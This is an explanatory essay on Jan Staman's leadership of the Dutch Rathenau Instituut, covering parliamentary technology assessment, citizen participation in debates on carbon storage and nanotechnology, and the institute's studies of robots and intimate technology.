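# Jan Staman's case for democratic technology assessment of robots and other emerging technologies

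## Parliamentary technology assessment and the institute Staman led

Jan Staman directed the Rathenau Instituut, the Dutch institute for technology assessment, from 2002 to 2015. According to a biographical note from FCT-UNL, the science faculty of NOVA University Lisbon, he studied veterinary medicine and Dutch law, spent eight years on the research staff of Utrecht University's veterinary faculty, and then held posts at the Ministry of Agriculture, Nature and Food Quality in The Hague. As director, he argued in forewords, columns and talks that politicians and citizens should judge new technologies early and help shape them.

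Technology assessment (TA) is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, meant to inform public and political decisions about it. Parliamentary TA is done mainly for a parliament. In a self-evaluation, the Rathenau Instituut (2006) wrote that TA should strengthen public debate and political judgement on the social and ethical questions that science and technology raise, and that it should examine systems already in use as well as new inventions. This scope includes livestock farming and water management, both of which the institute studied.

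The US Congress pioneered parliamentary technology assessment. Its Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which operated from 1974 to 1995. Members of Congress had to decide on matters such as acid rain, health care and the use of polygraphs, but few of them could check the technical claims made by agencies, companies and campaigners. The OTA gave members and committees their own analysis. Its governing board had twelve members of Congress, split equally between the parties and between the chambers, and its staff produced about 750 studies.

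European parliaments adopted the idea and changed it. *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad* describes a "second wave" of TA that involved interest groups and the wider public, and notes that the European bodies differ from the OTA in organisation, method and mission. Dutch TA was concerned with citizens from the beginning.

### From microelectronics to a permanent institute

In the late 1970s hardly anyone in the Netherlands had access to a computer, but the Minister for Science Policy saw that microelectronics might change a good deal and appointed a committee to map the opportunities and threats. Its chair was Gerhart Rathenau, a professor of experimental physics who had run the physics laboratory of the electronics company Philips in Eindhoven.

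ESB (1980), a Dutch economics weekly, reviewed the committee's report coolly. The reviewer found it clear about where the technology was heading, vague about the economic effects and almost empty on the social and cultural ones. The committee had itself written that it could only speculate about social and cultural influences, and it recommended research on the broadest possible basis. The Dutch case for a permanent TA body began with this admission by experts that they could not answer a large part of the minister's question.

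According to the Rathenau Instituut's *A lot can change in 35 years*, the committee wanted, besides research, citizens to take part in thinking about and discussing what the new technology would do to society. Heated disputes over nuclear energy and artificial reproduction made the advice more pressing. In 1986 the Minister of Education and Science founded the Nederlandse Organisatie voor Technologisch Aspectenonderzoek (NOTA). NOTA was meant to broaden both the criteria used in decisions about science and technology and the range of groups with a say in them. In 1994 the ministry revised the founding decree, wrote the term "technology assessment" into it and renamed the body after Rathenau, who had died in 1989.

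Ten years later the institute took on a second task, which it calls science system assessment. This is research into how funding and evaluation are organised, how scientific fields develop and how research groups function. The education minister had complained that important questions about science policy went unanswered or required one-off studies, and wanted a single accessible picture of how Dutch science worked. A new department started in autumn 2005 with four people. Its job was to supply verifiable facts for policy, whereas the TA department was meant to inform debate.

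The new task also exposed a weakness in the institute's position. It might one day have to study the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW), which housed the institute and is part of the Dutch science system. In 2006 the institute therefore asked for firm rules on its independence in both funding and content. An external committee that evaluated it that year wanted clear written agreements between the institute and the KNAW.

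### Who pays, who hosts and who decides

Those agreements went into a new founding decree, which was in preparation in 2008 and which the education minister, Ronald Plasterk, signed on 3 July 2009. The Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Instellingsbesluit Rathenau Instituut* (2009) first sets out whom the institute serves. An evaluation committee had asked for clarity on this in 1999, but the government of the day left it open. Under the decree, the institute contributes in particular to political judgement in both chambers of the Dutch parliament and in the European Parliament. Wim van Velzen, who chaired the institute's board, welcomed this in the Rathenau Instituut's *Jaarverslag 2008* as recognition that it may work for all three. The decree confirmed existing practice. The ministry acknowledges in its explanatory note that the institute had worked for the cabinet, society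 and parliament from the start, and by 2006 the institute already held a framework contract with STOA, the European Parliament's panel for assessing science and technology options.

The education ministry includes a sum for the institute in its grant to the KNAW, which must pass that sum on without delay. *Das niederländische Rathenau Instituut* (2012), an article in TAB-Brief, the newsletter of the German parliament's TA office, put the annual budget at about €5 million and the staff at about 50. The institute has no legal personality, so the KNAW employs its staff and represents it in law. The KNAW also appoints the director, but needs the agreement of the institute's board.

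That board has a chair and at most eight other members, who sit in a personal capacity for four years and can serve a second term. The sitting board nominates them, and the minister appoints them after consulting the KNAW and the WRR, the scientific council that advises the Dutch government on long-term policy. Before 2009, the KNAW and the WRR made the nominations. Letting the board propose its own successors was the decree's main way of preventing the KNAW from controlling the choice of subjects.

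To prepare the two-year work programme, staff outline the developments they expect to matter and discuss the outline with a programme council drawn from universities, business, politics and journalism. The board then picks themes that have a scientific or technological core, matter politically, socially or morally, and are likely to stimulate debate. It consults the KNAW, the WRR and the minister, adopts the programme, and must submit it before 1 January of the first year. It publishes the programme the same day. The minister adds a written position and sends both documents to the two chambers. Each year after that, the board must report how it dealt with the minister's position and any remarks from members of parliament.

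The order of these steps protects the institute more than any general promise of autonomy does. The minister can object to a theme, but the decree gives the minister no power to remove it, and because the programme is already public, an objection cannot stay private. In practice the timetable has been looser than the rule, and Plasterk's letter sending the 2009–2010 programme to the House of Representatives (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2009) is dated 14 October 2009, more than nine months into the period the programme covers.

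If the KNAW and the institute disagree about independence, either can take the dispute to the minister, who may appoint a mediator whose advice binds both. An external committee reviews the institute every five years, and the minister forwards its findings to parliament.

The KNAW and the government retain several powers over the institute. The KNAW can refuse, with reasons, to approve its budget. The minister sets the grant and can replace the decree, as Plasterk did with the 1994 version. The cabinet does not have to respond formally to the institute's reports, according to QANU's *Report regarding the Evaluation of the Rathenau Instituut 2006-2011* (2013). The same report records that the chair of the institute's board became state secretary at the education ministry in 2012, which suggests how close the institute and the ministry can be. The institute's tie to the KNAW has also remained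 contentious. It was still a point of discussion in the 2017 evaluation, according to Dialogic, the consultancy that supplied the evaluation committee's secretary.

In 2006 the institute distinguished independence from neutrality and held that good analysis should show which options exist, what they imply and which are dead ends. Two years later, Van Velzen warned that the institute must avoid political positions and was not any party's research bureau. These statements are in slight tension, because telling a parliament that a policy is a dead end will look like a political position to whoever proposed it.

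### Other ways to advise a parliament

The Dutch arrangement is one of several. The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA) links the bodies that advise parliaments on technology. Its *Organisational rules* distinguish three forms: a permanent committee of members of parliament, a unit within the parliamentary administration, and an independent institution with a standing mandate to advise. Nentwich's *Parliamentary Technology Assessment Institutions and Practices* compares fifteen such bodies in more detail, including the role of parliamentarians, funding, legal status and how topics are chosen.

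France's parliamentary office, OPECST, is a committee of deputies and senators who carry out the studies themselves. No other form offers better access to parliament, because the people who write a report also sit in the chamber that debates it. But this form is less removed from party politics, since every author has a party. Its public reach is also modest, since the outside partners that EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* lists for OPECST are scientific academies, the atomic energy commission and the national research centre. STOA is similar at European level. According to EPTA's *European Parliament*, 27 members from 11 committees decide what STOA does and carry political responsibility for it. STOA can commission outside research, and in 2008 the Rathenau Instituut and the German institute ITAS were preparing policy options on human enhancement for it.

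The United Kingdom's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is part of parliament. Its staff are nearby when members need a briefing, and they keep the trust of all parties by leaving recommendations to the politicians. Such an office can hardly campaign to put a neglected subject on the agenda, and its natural audience is members of parliament rather than voters.

The German Bundestag contracts its technology assessment out to ITAS, a research institute in Karlsruhe, which runs the parliament's TA office (TAB). A committee of the Bundestag decides which studies the office undertakes. Parliament gets scientific depth from people who do not depend on a party, and a committee that has asked for a study has some reason to read it. But the researchers give up control of the agenda, and the committee is unlikely to commission a study on a subject that no member wants to hear about.

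The Danish Board of Technology became known for citizen participation, especially for panels of lay people who question experts and then write their own advice. These panels give TA a public involvement that the other models lack, and a basis for claiming to represent more than specialists' views. They do little to improve TA's access to parliament, because members did not request the advice and can ignore it. The board is now a foundation called Democracy-X and an associate member of EPTA, a status for bodies that do not meet every condition for full membership.

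The Rathenau Instituut borrows from several of these. It chooses its own subjects and addresses the public, as the Danes do, but it also has a formal route into both chambers. No group of members of parliament has a stake in its reports, so it has to win their attention with each one. The ministry seems to have seen the problem, since in the note to the 2009 decree it asked for board members with a good feel for politics, alongside the experts.

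None of these designs guarantees influence. According to STOA's *Improving policy-making through Technology Assessment* (2015), Lars Klüver of the Danish foundation told the STOA panel in May 2015 that the effect of TA on legislation varies greatly from country to country.

### When support runs out

No design guarantees that a parliamentary technology assessment office will survive. The OTA had close ties to Congress and a board split evenly between the parties, but critics had attacked it since at least 1980, when the journalist Donald Lambro's book *Fat City* called it unnecessary and said it duplicated the work of others. After Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, the new Congress withdrew its funding, and the office, which had a budget of $21.9 million and a ceiling of 143 full-time staff, closed at the end of 1995. Some Republican lawmakers considered it wasteful and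 biased against their party, though another Republican, Amo Houghton, protested that Congress was cutting off a source of unbiased knowledge.

The Flemish Parliament did something similar on a smaller scale. It had its own institute for society and technology from 2000 and abolished it from 1 January 2013. The technology assessment work and several employees moved to VITO, a Flemish technological research organisation.

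In both cases, the parliament that received the advice used its power to end it. The Dutch institute is somewhat safer because a majority in the House cannot close it by striking out a line in parliament's own budget. But it is protected by a ministerial decree, which is easier to undo than a law, and a minister under pressure from a hostile majority might well undo it. An institute in this position needs supporters in several parties before a crisis arises. Closure is not always permanent. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a team to take on the OTA's former mission. The team began with the equivalent of 49 full-time staff and has since grown to more than 100.

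### The 2008 conference in The Hague

European TA bodies also support one another through EPTA, a network they formed in 1990 on a proposal from POST and under the patronage of the president of the European Parliament. It has a light structure, with a council of members of parliament and representatives of advisory boards that steers it and a presidency that passes each year to another full member, which hosts the annual conference. EPTA now has 14 full members and 10 associates, including bodies from the United States, Chile, Japan and South Korea.

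The Rathenau Instituut held the EPTA presidency in 2008, six years into Staman's directorship. In October it hosted a conference for the network in the chamber of the Dutch House of Representatives on what TA could learn from others. The four sessions dealt with commerce, science, the citizen and globalisation. Most of the speakers came from outside TA, including the chemist Michael Braungart, the environmental health scientist Ellen Silbergeld, the sociologist Nikolas Rose and the climate scientist Pier Vellinga. The institute asked outsiders and members of parliament to criticise the field. In its own annual report, it described this approach as new for EPTA and probably unusual elsewhere, but did not report what the critics said.

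## Bringing citizens into the debate, 2002 to 2011

Most of the outside speakers at the 2008 conference in The Hague were specialists. Staman argued in those years, mainly in columns and forewords, that people without expertise should also help judge new technologies, before governments and companies settle their plans. He also spoke widely on the technologies themselves. For 2008 alone, the Rathenau Instituut listed talks he gave in Vienna on privacy and security, in Barcelona on synthetic biology and in Delft on the ethics of radio-tag chips.

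### Why expertise was not enough

In his column for the 2008 annual report, Staman wrote that the technical options for energy had multiplied while public support seemed to be shrinking. Residents of Urk were resisting a wind farm, and people in Barendrecht, a town near Rotterdam, were worried about a plan to store carbon dioxide (CO2) underground. Governments and companies answered them with scientific research, which did not settle the matter. Staman suggested that officials start from their own uncertainties instead, since this would at least make them more credible. He wrote that citizens and politicians were "condemned to each other" on energy, so citizens had to take part from the beginning.

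Staman took sides on energy itself in the column, arguing that sustainable sources would be unable to meet Dutch demand for decades, that the country would also need fossil fuels and possibly nuclear power, and that it could not dismiss CO2 storage if it helped. He added that investment in the old sources must not block clean energy later. Public support was essential, according to the column's title, but a reader in Barendrecht could fairly have wondered whether Staman wanted to hear the town's opinion or change it.

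People can be involved from the beginning only if someone notices that a new technology is emerging. Staman discussed this in September 2009 in his foreword to *Leven als bouwpakket* ("Life as a construction kit"), edited by Swierstra, Boenink and colleagues (2009). In 2003 he had been asked to draft the ethical, social and legal part of a European expert group's work on converging technologies, the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and brain science. An American workshop had presented this merger as a way to improve human performance. The European group directed it towards social purposes such as education and energy, and called for constant monitoring, early ethical reflection and broad public involvement.

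Staman thought the Netherlands was well placed to follow that advice, because the cabinet had just appointed a committee to run a two-year public dialogue on nanotechnology, the study and manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He hoped the dialogue would leave room to discuss developments that could change the rules between countries and between groups of people over decades.

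Staman wrote his next column, in the Rathenau Instituut's *Jaarverslag 2009*, after errors in a report by the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, had caused a furious row. He concluded that science cannot act as referee in large public disputes. He borrowed from David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who called reason the slave of the passions. Research works well when people share a goal and need to know how to reach it. When their values conflict, Staman wrote, research makes a solution harder to find, and politicians have to choose.

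He also said that politicians will always pick the findings that suit them from scientific reports, and that the IPCC had made this almost impossible by absorbing every climate scientist on earth. This was an exaggeration, since most climate scientists have never written for the panel. Politicians who can choose among findings can also ignore the inconvenient ones. His point about values is stronger. If a dispute over CO2 storage is partly about what kind of energy supply people want, geologists cannot end it, and citizens have relevant knowledge that geologists lack.

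A year later Staman wrote in a column that he dreaded a society in which citizens could respond to problems only with indifference or anger. He expected more good from open debate than from the combined knowledge of scientists, engineers and policymakers, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Jaarverslag 2010*. The English edition, *Annual Report 2010*, presents this as a conviction rather than an expectation. Staman gave no evidence for it in the column, but the institute's projects supply some.

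### How the institute consulted people

The institute's usual method was the focus group, a guided discussion among a small number of people. In 2009 it held focus groups with a total of 38 people to prepare the Senate, the upper house of the Dutch parliament, for a debate on a national electronic patient record. Geert Munnichs, the researcher in charge, told the Rathenau Instituut that a survey would have been more representative but also more superficial. In a group, the researcher can ask follow-up questions and participants can respond to each other.

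The participants did not want insurers or mortgage lenders to see their records, and they wanted to be able to hide certain data or deny certain doctors access. They also knew little about the plan. Many assumed that the public discussion had not started and that they would hear more later, so the government could not treat the lack of an objection as consent. A questionnaire that only counted supporters and opponents would probably have missed this.

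Focus groups do less well when the choice is technical. For one study, the agriculture ministry wanted to know what the public thought of alternatives to killing some thirty million male chicks a year, such as determining the sex inside the egg. The Rathenau Instituut reported that participants found these alternatives hard to weigh. The minister nevertheless announced that she wanted further research into the three that scored best.

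Citizens' panels are larger and more formal. In September 2009 the institute ran the Dutch part of World Wide Views on Global Warming, a forum held in 38 countries. Nearly a hundred people, who had read about the subject beforehand, met in small groups for a day in The Hague. Moderators took every table through the same programme, which made the answers comparable. The organisers sent the recommendations to the climate negotiators in Copenhagen.

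At expert meetings, members of parliament heard from specialists and sometimes also heard findings from citizens. In March 2008, twenty members of the two chambers heard fifteen experts on data protection. The meeting showed that politicians knew little about how investigators used personal data. The institute followed it with a Message to Parliament, a short briefing that turns a study into points for members, and asked for better supervision of the police and security services. For the meeting on the patient record, the experts first wrote position papers, which the institute used to draft a note on the open questions. At the meeting, participants also heard what the focus groups had said. Ing Yoe Tan, a Labour senator, said such meetings helped the Senate check what it heard from the health ministry.

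The Glass Body, a festival held in Rotterdam in February 2008 with the newspaper NRC Handelsblad, offered fifty speakers, theatre, film and debates. It drew more than 1,000 visitors, and four members of parliament took an active part. In 2010 the institute co-produced a play about a landing on Mars, which toured six cities and ended each night with a debate on who makes the rules in virtual worlds. Such events can interest people in a subject, but the visitors choose to come, so their applause is weak evidence of public opinion.

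### Carbon storage and Barendrecht

In 2008 the Dutch government wanted to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 30% by 2020, and a main part of its policy was capturing CO2 and pumping it into empty gas fields. The institute used focus groups to find out what Dutch people thought of the idea. Its annual report does not give the number of participants, but it reports that they mainly asked whether storage would really help bring about an affordable, sustainable and reliable energy supply. They doubted that it was a sustainable solution in the way wind power is. Their concerns went beyond not wanting CO2 under their own homes, contrary to a common assumption about public protest.

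On 4 September 2008 the institute presented the report, *Schoon fossiel of vuilstort?* ("Clean fossil or rubbish dump?"), to the energy spokespersons of several parties in the House of Representatives. Five days later two of the institute's researchers, Jurgen Ganzevles and Rinie van Est, published an article in the newspaper Trouw under a headline about CO2 remaining CO2 even underground. According to the institute, people in the energy sector and the parliamentary committee for the environment took up the recommendations.

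Meanwhile Shell wanted to start a CO2 storage demonstration project under Barendrecht. The residents turned against it because they considered the health risks too great, feared for the value of their houses and felt that others had made the decision behind their backs. They also asked whether the country needed CO2 storage. Jan Paul van Soest, an environmental consultant who had led a debate session for the study, warned that the climate target would be hard to reach if the project fell through. He told the Rathenau Instituut that policymakers have to know what citizens think, or things can go wrong, as they did in Barendrecht.

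The protests grew until the national government backed down, as Staman noted in his column on 2010. He listed the affair among the dead ends that the institute's new programme council saw in Dutch society.

The case supports Staman in that the focus groups had raised the question of need that the residents later put to Shell and the government, and members of parliament had it in front of them in September 2008. But the groups discussed storage in general, and people can more easily take the broad view when they have not been told that the gas will go under their own street. Health and house prices, the most personal worries, mattered a great deal in Barendrecht. The case also does not show that earlier talks would have saved the project, because the town might have refused sooner. Van Soest concluded that government should prepare its communication with citizens better. Staman asked for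 more, since better communication can still come after the decision.

### Embryo research

The institute's study of embryo research, which it presented to the state secretary for health in April 2008, found a similar gap between citizens and politicians. Parliament argued mostly about the moral status of the embryo. Citizens cared about that and about the donor's say over the material, the protection of women and the role of commercial parties. They accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment, but saw creating embryos for research as a serious dilemma and supported the existing moratorium on it.

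Later that year the cabinet disagreed over a related question, whether a hospital in Maastricht could select embryos to avoid a hereditary breast cancer gene. It eventually allowed the selection, provided a hospital committee kept reviewing each case. Consulting citizens early helps politicians only if the institute picks questions they will soon have to decide, and the study had covered research on embryos but not this kind of selection. Hans Evers, a gynaecologist at the hospital who sat on the study's advisory committee, regretted that nobody had examined the matter two years earlier, when his team stopped its work after a previous state secretary objected.

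### Ten lessons and a national dialogue

Nanotechnology offered a chance to start the debate before positions had hardened. In July 2008 Lucien Hanssen, Bart Walhout and Rinie van Est published *Tien lessen voor een nanodialoog* ("Ten lessons for a nanodialogue"). Its first two lessons were to separate safety risks from the wider debate and then to deal with those risks. Walhout told the Rathenau Instituut that no one needs a national discussion to establish that possible harm from nanoparticles calls for government action. But if the government neglects the risks, he said, they take up all the attention and people never discuss what the technology may do to society.

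Three of the other lessons were that government should involve civil society organisations in making policy, help the smaller ones take part and be open to the subjects they want to raise. Government should also give clear information about products, risk policy and uncertainties, seek a widely supported public agenda and join existing discussions where possible. It should inform citizens about the social side of nanotechnology. The last lesson was to involve citizens on a small scale.

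The cabinet's committee, the Commissie Maatschappelijke Dialoog Nanotechnologie, started in March 2009 and chose a broader design, which it described in *Verantwoord verder met nanotechnologie* (2011). It invited everyone, through the media, to propose projects and selected 35, rather than holding a dialogue of its own. A survey in August 2009 had found that 46% of the public had never heard of nanotechnology, and only 30% of those who had heard of it knew what the term meant. The committee therefore began with information and moved on to discussion. Thirteen projects provided information, six raised awareness and sixteen were dialogues, whose organising teams had to include both supporters and opponents. The projects ranged from school lessons and television documentaries to theatre and science cafés.

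In January 2011 the committee summed up the public's attitude as "responsibly onward". Hardly anyone wanted to stop nanotechnology or to invest in it without limit. People became more cautious as products came closer to the body. They had few questions about a coating on a window and more about particles in cosmetics, and they wanted food to be thoroughly tested. Medical uses had the most support.

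The dialogue did less to improve general knowledge of nanotechnology. At the end, only a minority of the population could picture anything concrete when they heard the word, and a third of those who said they knew the term still found it vague. The committee attributed this partly to the technology being at an early stage, when few people had knowingly used a product based on it. This is a difficulty for Staman's programme, because citizens know least about a technology while they can still influence it.

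Swierstra, van de Wijngaert and Hilbrink (2011), in *Publieksonderzoek naar de gevolgen van nanotechnologie*, analysed the dialogue's online study, in which 4,854 people read short stories about possible uses of nanotechnology over three months. Participants gave their opinion before and after learning about side effects. Most said they had come to think about nanotechnology with more nuance. The extra information made them more negative about some uses, such as miniature laboratories on a chip, and somewhat more positive about others, such as those in food and sport. The researchers suspected that participants had learned to expect side effects and, in later weeks, allowed for them from the start.

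Two of the ten lessons can be checked against this experience. The committee concluded, as the institute had advised in 2008, that dialogues work best in small meetings such as focus groups and workshops, and poorly on internet forums. Keeping risk separate from the wider debate proved harder, because risks came up under every theme. Participants disagreed about whether a product should stay off the market until it is proven safe or whether weighing its likely benefits and harms is enough. Toxicologists cannot settle that question, because it depends on how much uncertainty people will accept and for what benefit.

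Staman's hope for a longer view was only partly fulfilled. The stories in the online study dealt with artificial life, an arms race and the improvement of human beings. But the committee found that its projects had neglected what nanotechnology might do for poor countries. It also advised future organisers to discuss concrete products because these prompt the best questions. Discussing a product such as sun cream, however, does not easily lead to questions about relations between countries in thirty years' time.

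### Objections to participation

Thirty-eight people cannot represent a country, and larger numbers do not solve the problem by themselves. Participants in the online study had signed themselves up, and 60% had some affinity with science or technology. Only 9% had never heard of nanotechnology, against 46% in the survey of the general public. Munnichs gave the usual reply, that groups show how people reason and surveys show how many agree. The nanotechnology committee acted on this by running representative surveys alongside its projects, and the basic attitudes in the final survey resembled those in the dialogue. Swierstra and colleagues add that decision-makers in science, industry and government do not represent the public either, and are more optimistic about nanotechnology than the general population. A small group of citizens can correct that bias without representing everyone, as long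 as nobody presents its opinion as the nation's.

Others suspected that dialogue served to win acceptance. Pieter van Broekhuizen, who led a project in which European trade unions and environmental groups worked out their position on nanotechnology, asked in the Rathenau Instituut's own magazine whether the public debate was "orchestrated" to remove barriers to growth. The institute gave some grounds for this suspicion. Frans Brom, its head of technology assessment, wrote in its report on 2009 that involving people matters because it makes innovation possible, and Staman had called support essential.

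In its defence, the institute printed the accusation, the committee required dialogue teams to include opponents, and information made some participants more critical. Brom also wanted to ask distrustful people why they were distrustful, which goes beyond selling them a product. Still, none of these dialogues gave citizens a vote on whether a technology should go ahead. The clearest refusal of the period came from Barendrecht, where residents stopped a project by protesting, outside any procedure that the institute or the government had designed. Van Broekhuizen's suspicion will remain reasonable until organisers say beforehand which decisions a dialogue can still change.

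Political theorists such as Chantal Mouffe object to the ideal of reasoned consensus because it can hide conflicts that politics ought to bring into the open. The nanotechnology dialogue illustrates this danger. The Commissie Maatschappelijke Dialoog Nanotechnologie reported a striking consensus, but most participants in the online study saw either great opportunities and small risks or the reverse, and few were in between. The optimists included more men, highly educated people and atheists, and the pessimists more women, less educated people and religious people, though most of these differences were modest. Both camps could accept "responsibly onward" because the phrase leaves open how much caution is responsible.

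The committee did record that researchers and companies were generally positive while consumer and environmental organisations saw more drawbacks, so readers who looked beyond the slogan could see the disagreement. The objection applies less to Staman's own position than to the committee's. He had written in his column on 2009 that values conflict and that politicians must find a way through. On that view, a public debate can be useful to politicians even when the participants still disagree at the end.

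## Staman on robots and intimate technology, 2011 to 2014

The institute's plans for 2011 and 2012 began with the public distrust that Staman had described in his columns. According to the Rathenau Instituut's *Werkprogramma 2011-2012* (2011), many citizens no longer felt represented by the traditional parties and demanded accountability from politicians, judges and other authorities. Large systems such as road traffic, livestock farming and big databases also kept getting stuck. The institute wanted to help rebuild trust between society, government and science, strengthen democratic procedures and mediate conflicts when asked. Wim van Velzen, the chair, signed the foreword, and Staman was the board's secretary.

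The programme had nine themes, none of them on robots. The closest was converging technologies, which Staman had worked on for the European expert group. The draft programme, the Rathenau Instituut's *Werkprogramma 2011-2012* (2010), put this theme first and listed robotics among its results. The final version put the theme fifth.

The Rathenau Instituut chose intimate technology, meaning technology that moves ever closer to the skin and under it, as the theme for its 25th anniversary in 2011. Its *Jaarverslag 2011* describes a week of television documentaries, a weblog by invited experts and a competition in the newspaper nrc.next to design a technology that comes slightly too close. The winner proposed an app that infers people's thoughts from their visible behaviour. Martijn van Calmthout, a journalist at de Volkskrant, said in the same annual report that the institute could still seem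 elitist and should go and stand in a market.

Officials had meanwhile begun to ask about robots. The Rathenau Instituut and the Ministry of Security and Justice held two sessions, in 2009 and 2011, at which nine scientists briefed the ministry's top thirty people on robotics and human enhancement. Jacqueline de Jong, who organised the sessions for the ministry, told the institute that administrators and ministers knew nothing about the state of a field like robotics. After the second session, the minister ordered an agenda for intelligent robots.

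Staman does not mention robots in his own annual columns. His five words for 2011 were China, Europe, excellence, innovation and the electronic patient record. He expected China to become the country that embodies progress, and he was waiting for the first university to reject rankings. He wrote that everything that could go wrong with the patient record had gone wrong, as usual in large IT projects, and that fortunately the Senate had stepped in.

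His list in the Rathenau Instituut's *Annual Report 2012* began with trust. People still trusted science, but they trusted politics less and had become more anxious. He observed that the institute came from a tradition of deliberative democracy, in which people resolve conflicts through dialogue, while the country seemed to live in an "agonistic democracy" of factions that argue constantly. Staman used "agonistic" for an impasse that institutes like his would have to break, whereas Mouffe uses it for a contest between opponents that keeps politics healthy. Two years earlier he had put his hopes in open debate, but he now had to admit that much actual debate led nowhere.

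### The foreword to *Overal robots*

*Overal robots* ("Robots everywhere"; Royakkers, Daemen and van Est, 2012) examined robots in the home, care, traffic, policing and the armed forces. Eva, a care robot built by students in Delft, presented the first copy in May 2012.

Staman began his three-page foreword with examples of robots at work. American drones were searching for terrorists over Afghanistan, a robot had the lead in a Japanese play, and a robot called Eva was learning to do housework the way its user liked. The institute called this "new robotics". Japan was investing in it because its population was ageing, the United States and the European Commission were also spending heavily on it, and Dutch researchers were seeking public money for their own programme.

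Staman stated as fact that robots would let people live at home for longer, make roads safer and eventually take over dirty, dull or dangerous work. He also wrote that robots would make life harder, because people would have to think, argue and form an opinion about the questions robots raise. Innovation, he wrote, is about more than developing technology, and the challenge is to see and weigh the opportunities and risks as early as possible, because it is people who must shape the automation of love and death.

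In the most original of the foreword's twelve questions, Staman asked whether it could become wrong not to use a robot. Debates about robots usually concern whether a use is permissible. He asked whether it would one day be reprehensible to order soldiers to risk death when a military robot could have done the job, and whether the Netherlands had to make its roads as safe as the best available technology allowed, as Sweden had chosen to do.

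On policing, Staman asked which uses of technology were desirable, whether officers would lose skills built up over years, and whether technology would strengthen the controlling side of police work at the expense of the social side. On war, he asked whether operating a robot from a distance also creates a moral distance from the consequences. Supporters expected less psychological harm to soldiers and more rational decisions. Critics worried about a young operator who had compared the work to a video game. In care, robots could teach autistic people to recognise emotions in small, safe steps, but people who spend too much time with socially skilled machines might forget how to cope with rejection or make up after a quarrel.

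### From questions to recommendations

Royakkers and colleagues went further in the book on most of these points. In discussing the duty to use robots, they drew on the philosopher Bradley Strawser, who considers it wrong to expose a soldier to a lethal risk that a machine could take instead. They applied this principle of unnecessary risk to traffic. More than 35,000 people a year were dying on European roads, and experts thought compulsory speed limiters that intervene when a driver goes too fast could help halve that number. In 1997 the Swedish parliament had adopted Vision Zero, a policy based on the principle that deaths and serious injuries on the road are unacceptable. Royakkers and colleagues also gave the main objection, which is that people have less room to decide for themselves when the state enforces safety through machines.

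The duty is easiest to defend when the machine takes over a danger and creates no new one. Qatar replaced the children who rode in its camel races with small robots that operators steer from cars beside the track. Robots that dismantle roadside bombs are a similar case. Armed drones are harder to justify in this way. They protect the operator, but the authors warned that remote control can lower the threshold for using force, and protecting the soldier may then endanger other people.

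The authors distinguished a "man in the loop", who controls the machine, from a "man on the loop", whom the system advises, and a "man out of the loop", whose machine acts independently. (Elsewhere "on the loop" usually means that a person supervises the machine and can intervene.) They expected mostly the first two in the near future. They thought housework required too many small decisions for a robot to take it over, and that care robots would not be widely used within ten years, though remote care probably would be. Self-driving cars, they thought, might gradually become common around 2030.

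*Robotrevolutie vraagt om actie* ("Robot revolution calls for action", 2012) is the Rathenau Instituut's Message to Parliament based on the book. In it, the institute asks politicians to work out which tasks robots should and should not do. It says the government should soon seek an international ban on autonomous armed robots, because humanitarian law requires that someone can be held responsible for an unwanted outcome, and a robot cannot be. On care, it says that robots would not solve staff shortages, since they shift work around more than they replace staff, and that politicians should deal with privacy and liability straight away.

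The Message is less consistent on cars. One heading calls for compulsory robot cars, but the text below it asks policymakers only to consider seriously whether to require driver assistance such as the speed limiter. On the next page the researchers advocate making it compulsory. In the book they had asked for a political debate, and Staman had only posed the question. A member of parliament who read all three would have struggled to tell how firm the advice was.

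### Intimate technology

While the robot book was in preparation, the institute and European partners worked on Making Perfect Life, a study of two trends for STOA. In the first, which they called "biology becomes technology", engineers treat living things as something they can design or repair. Examples are cultured heart valves and electrodes that reduce trembling in people with Parkinson's disease. In the second, "technology becomes biology", machines acquire traits of living things, such as learning or responding to emotions.

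Van Est told the Rathenau Instituut that tens of thousands of patients worldwide had electrodes in their brains that also affected their behaviour. The study raised the question of who is responsible if such a patient suddenly starts to behave in an extreme way. At a meeting in the European Parliament, Vittorio Prodi MEP welcomed the study as a framework for new rules and said that politicians must convince citizens that bio-engineering does not endanger human dignity. His statement assumes that there is no such danger, but a public debate ought to leave that question open.

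*Intieme technologie* ("Intimate technology"; Van Est, Rerimassie et al., 2014) applied the two trends to people and sorted the resulting technologies into four groups. Technology "in us" includes brain implants and cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear. Technology "between us" includes the social media through which people present themselves and keep in touch. Technology "about us" gathers knowledge, as when a supermarket records purchases or a camera measures a heartbeat from the skin. Technology "like us" imitates people and includes chatbots, which were becoming more lifelike.

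The first and last categories follow directly from the two trends in the STOA study. The middle two come from the further observation that relations between people change when machines become part of private and social life. The scheme is useful because it brings implants, loyalty cards and chatbots into one discussion, although different laws and ministries deal with them. However, its categories overlap. For example, a phone connects people, collects data about them and can talk to them.

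Most of the implants in the essay restore or extend an ability, but a chip under the skin can make a woman infertile for a year. Paul Vlaardingerbroek, a professor of family law, had argued that child protection services should consider using it on people with a drug addiction or a mental disorder. Van Est and colleagues called compulsory temporary sterilisation highly controversial. The example shows why a debate about intimate technology has to cover more than privacy.

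Staman's foreword to the essay, published in January 2014, is more definite than the one on robots. He wrote that a wave of products was already rolling over the reader and that it affected basic rights: privacy, the integrity of the body, a safe environment, property, and freedom of thought and conscience. He thought the most sensitive ethical questions concerned the use of IT to influence behaviour, and that government had hardly begun to deal with these technologies except on privacy.

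Staman proposed building on government's experience with biomedical technology and biotechnology. This is a sensible place to start, since medicine has long used informed consent and ethical review. But those safeguards depend on an identifiable doctor or researcher, a patient and an intervention that the patient can refuse. Staman expected biomedical techniques to spread on a massive scale outside medical practice, where there may be no doctor to hold to account and users agree to conditions they have not read. The principles of medical ethics may carry over, but enforcing them would require new methods.

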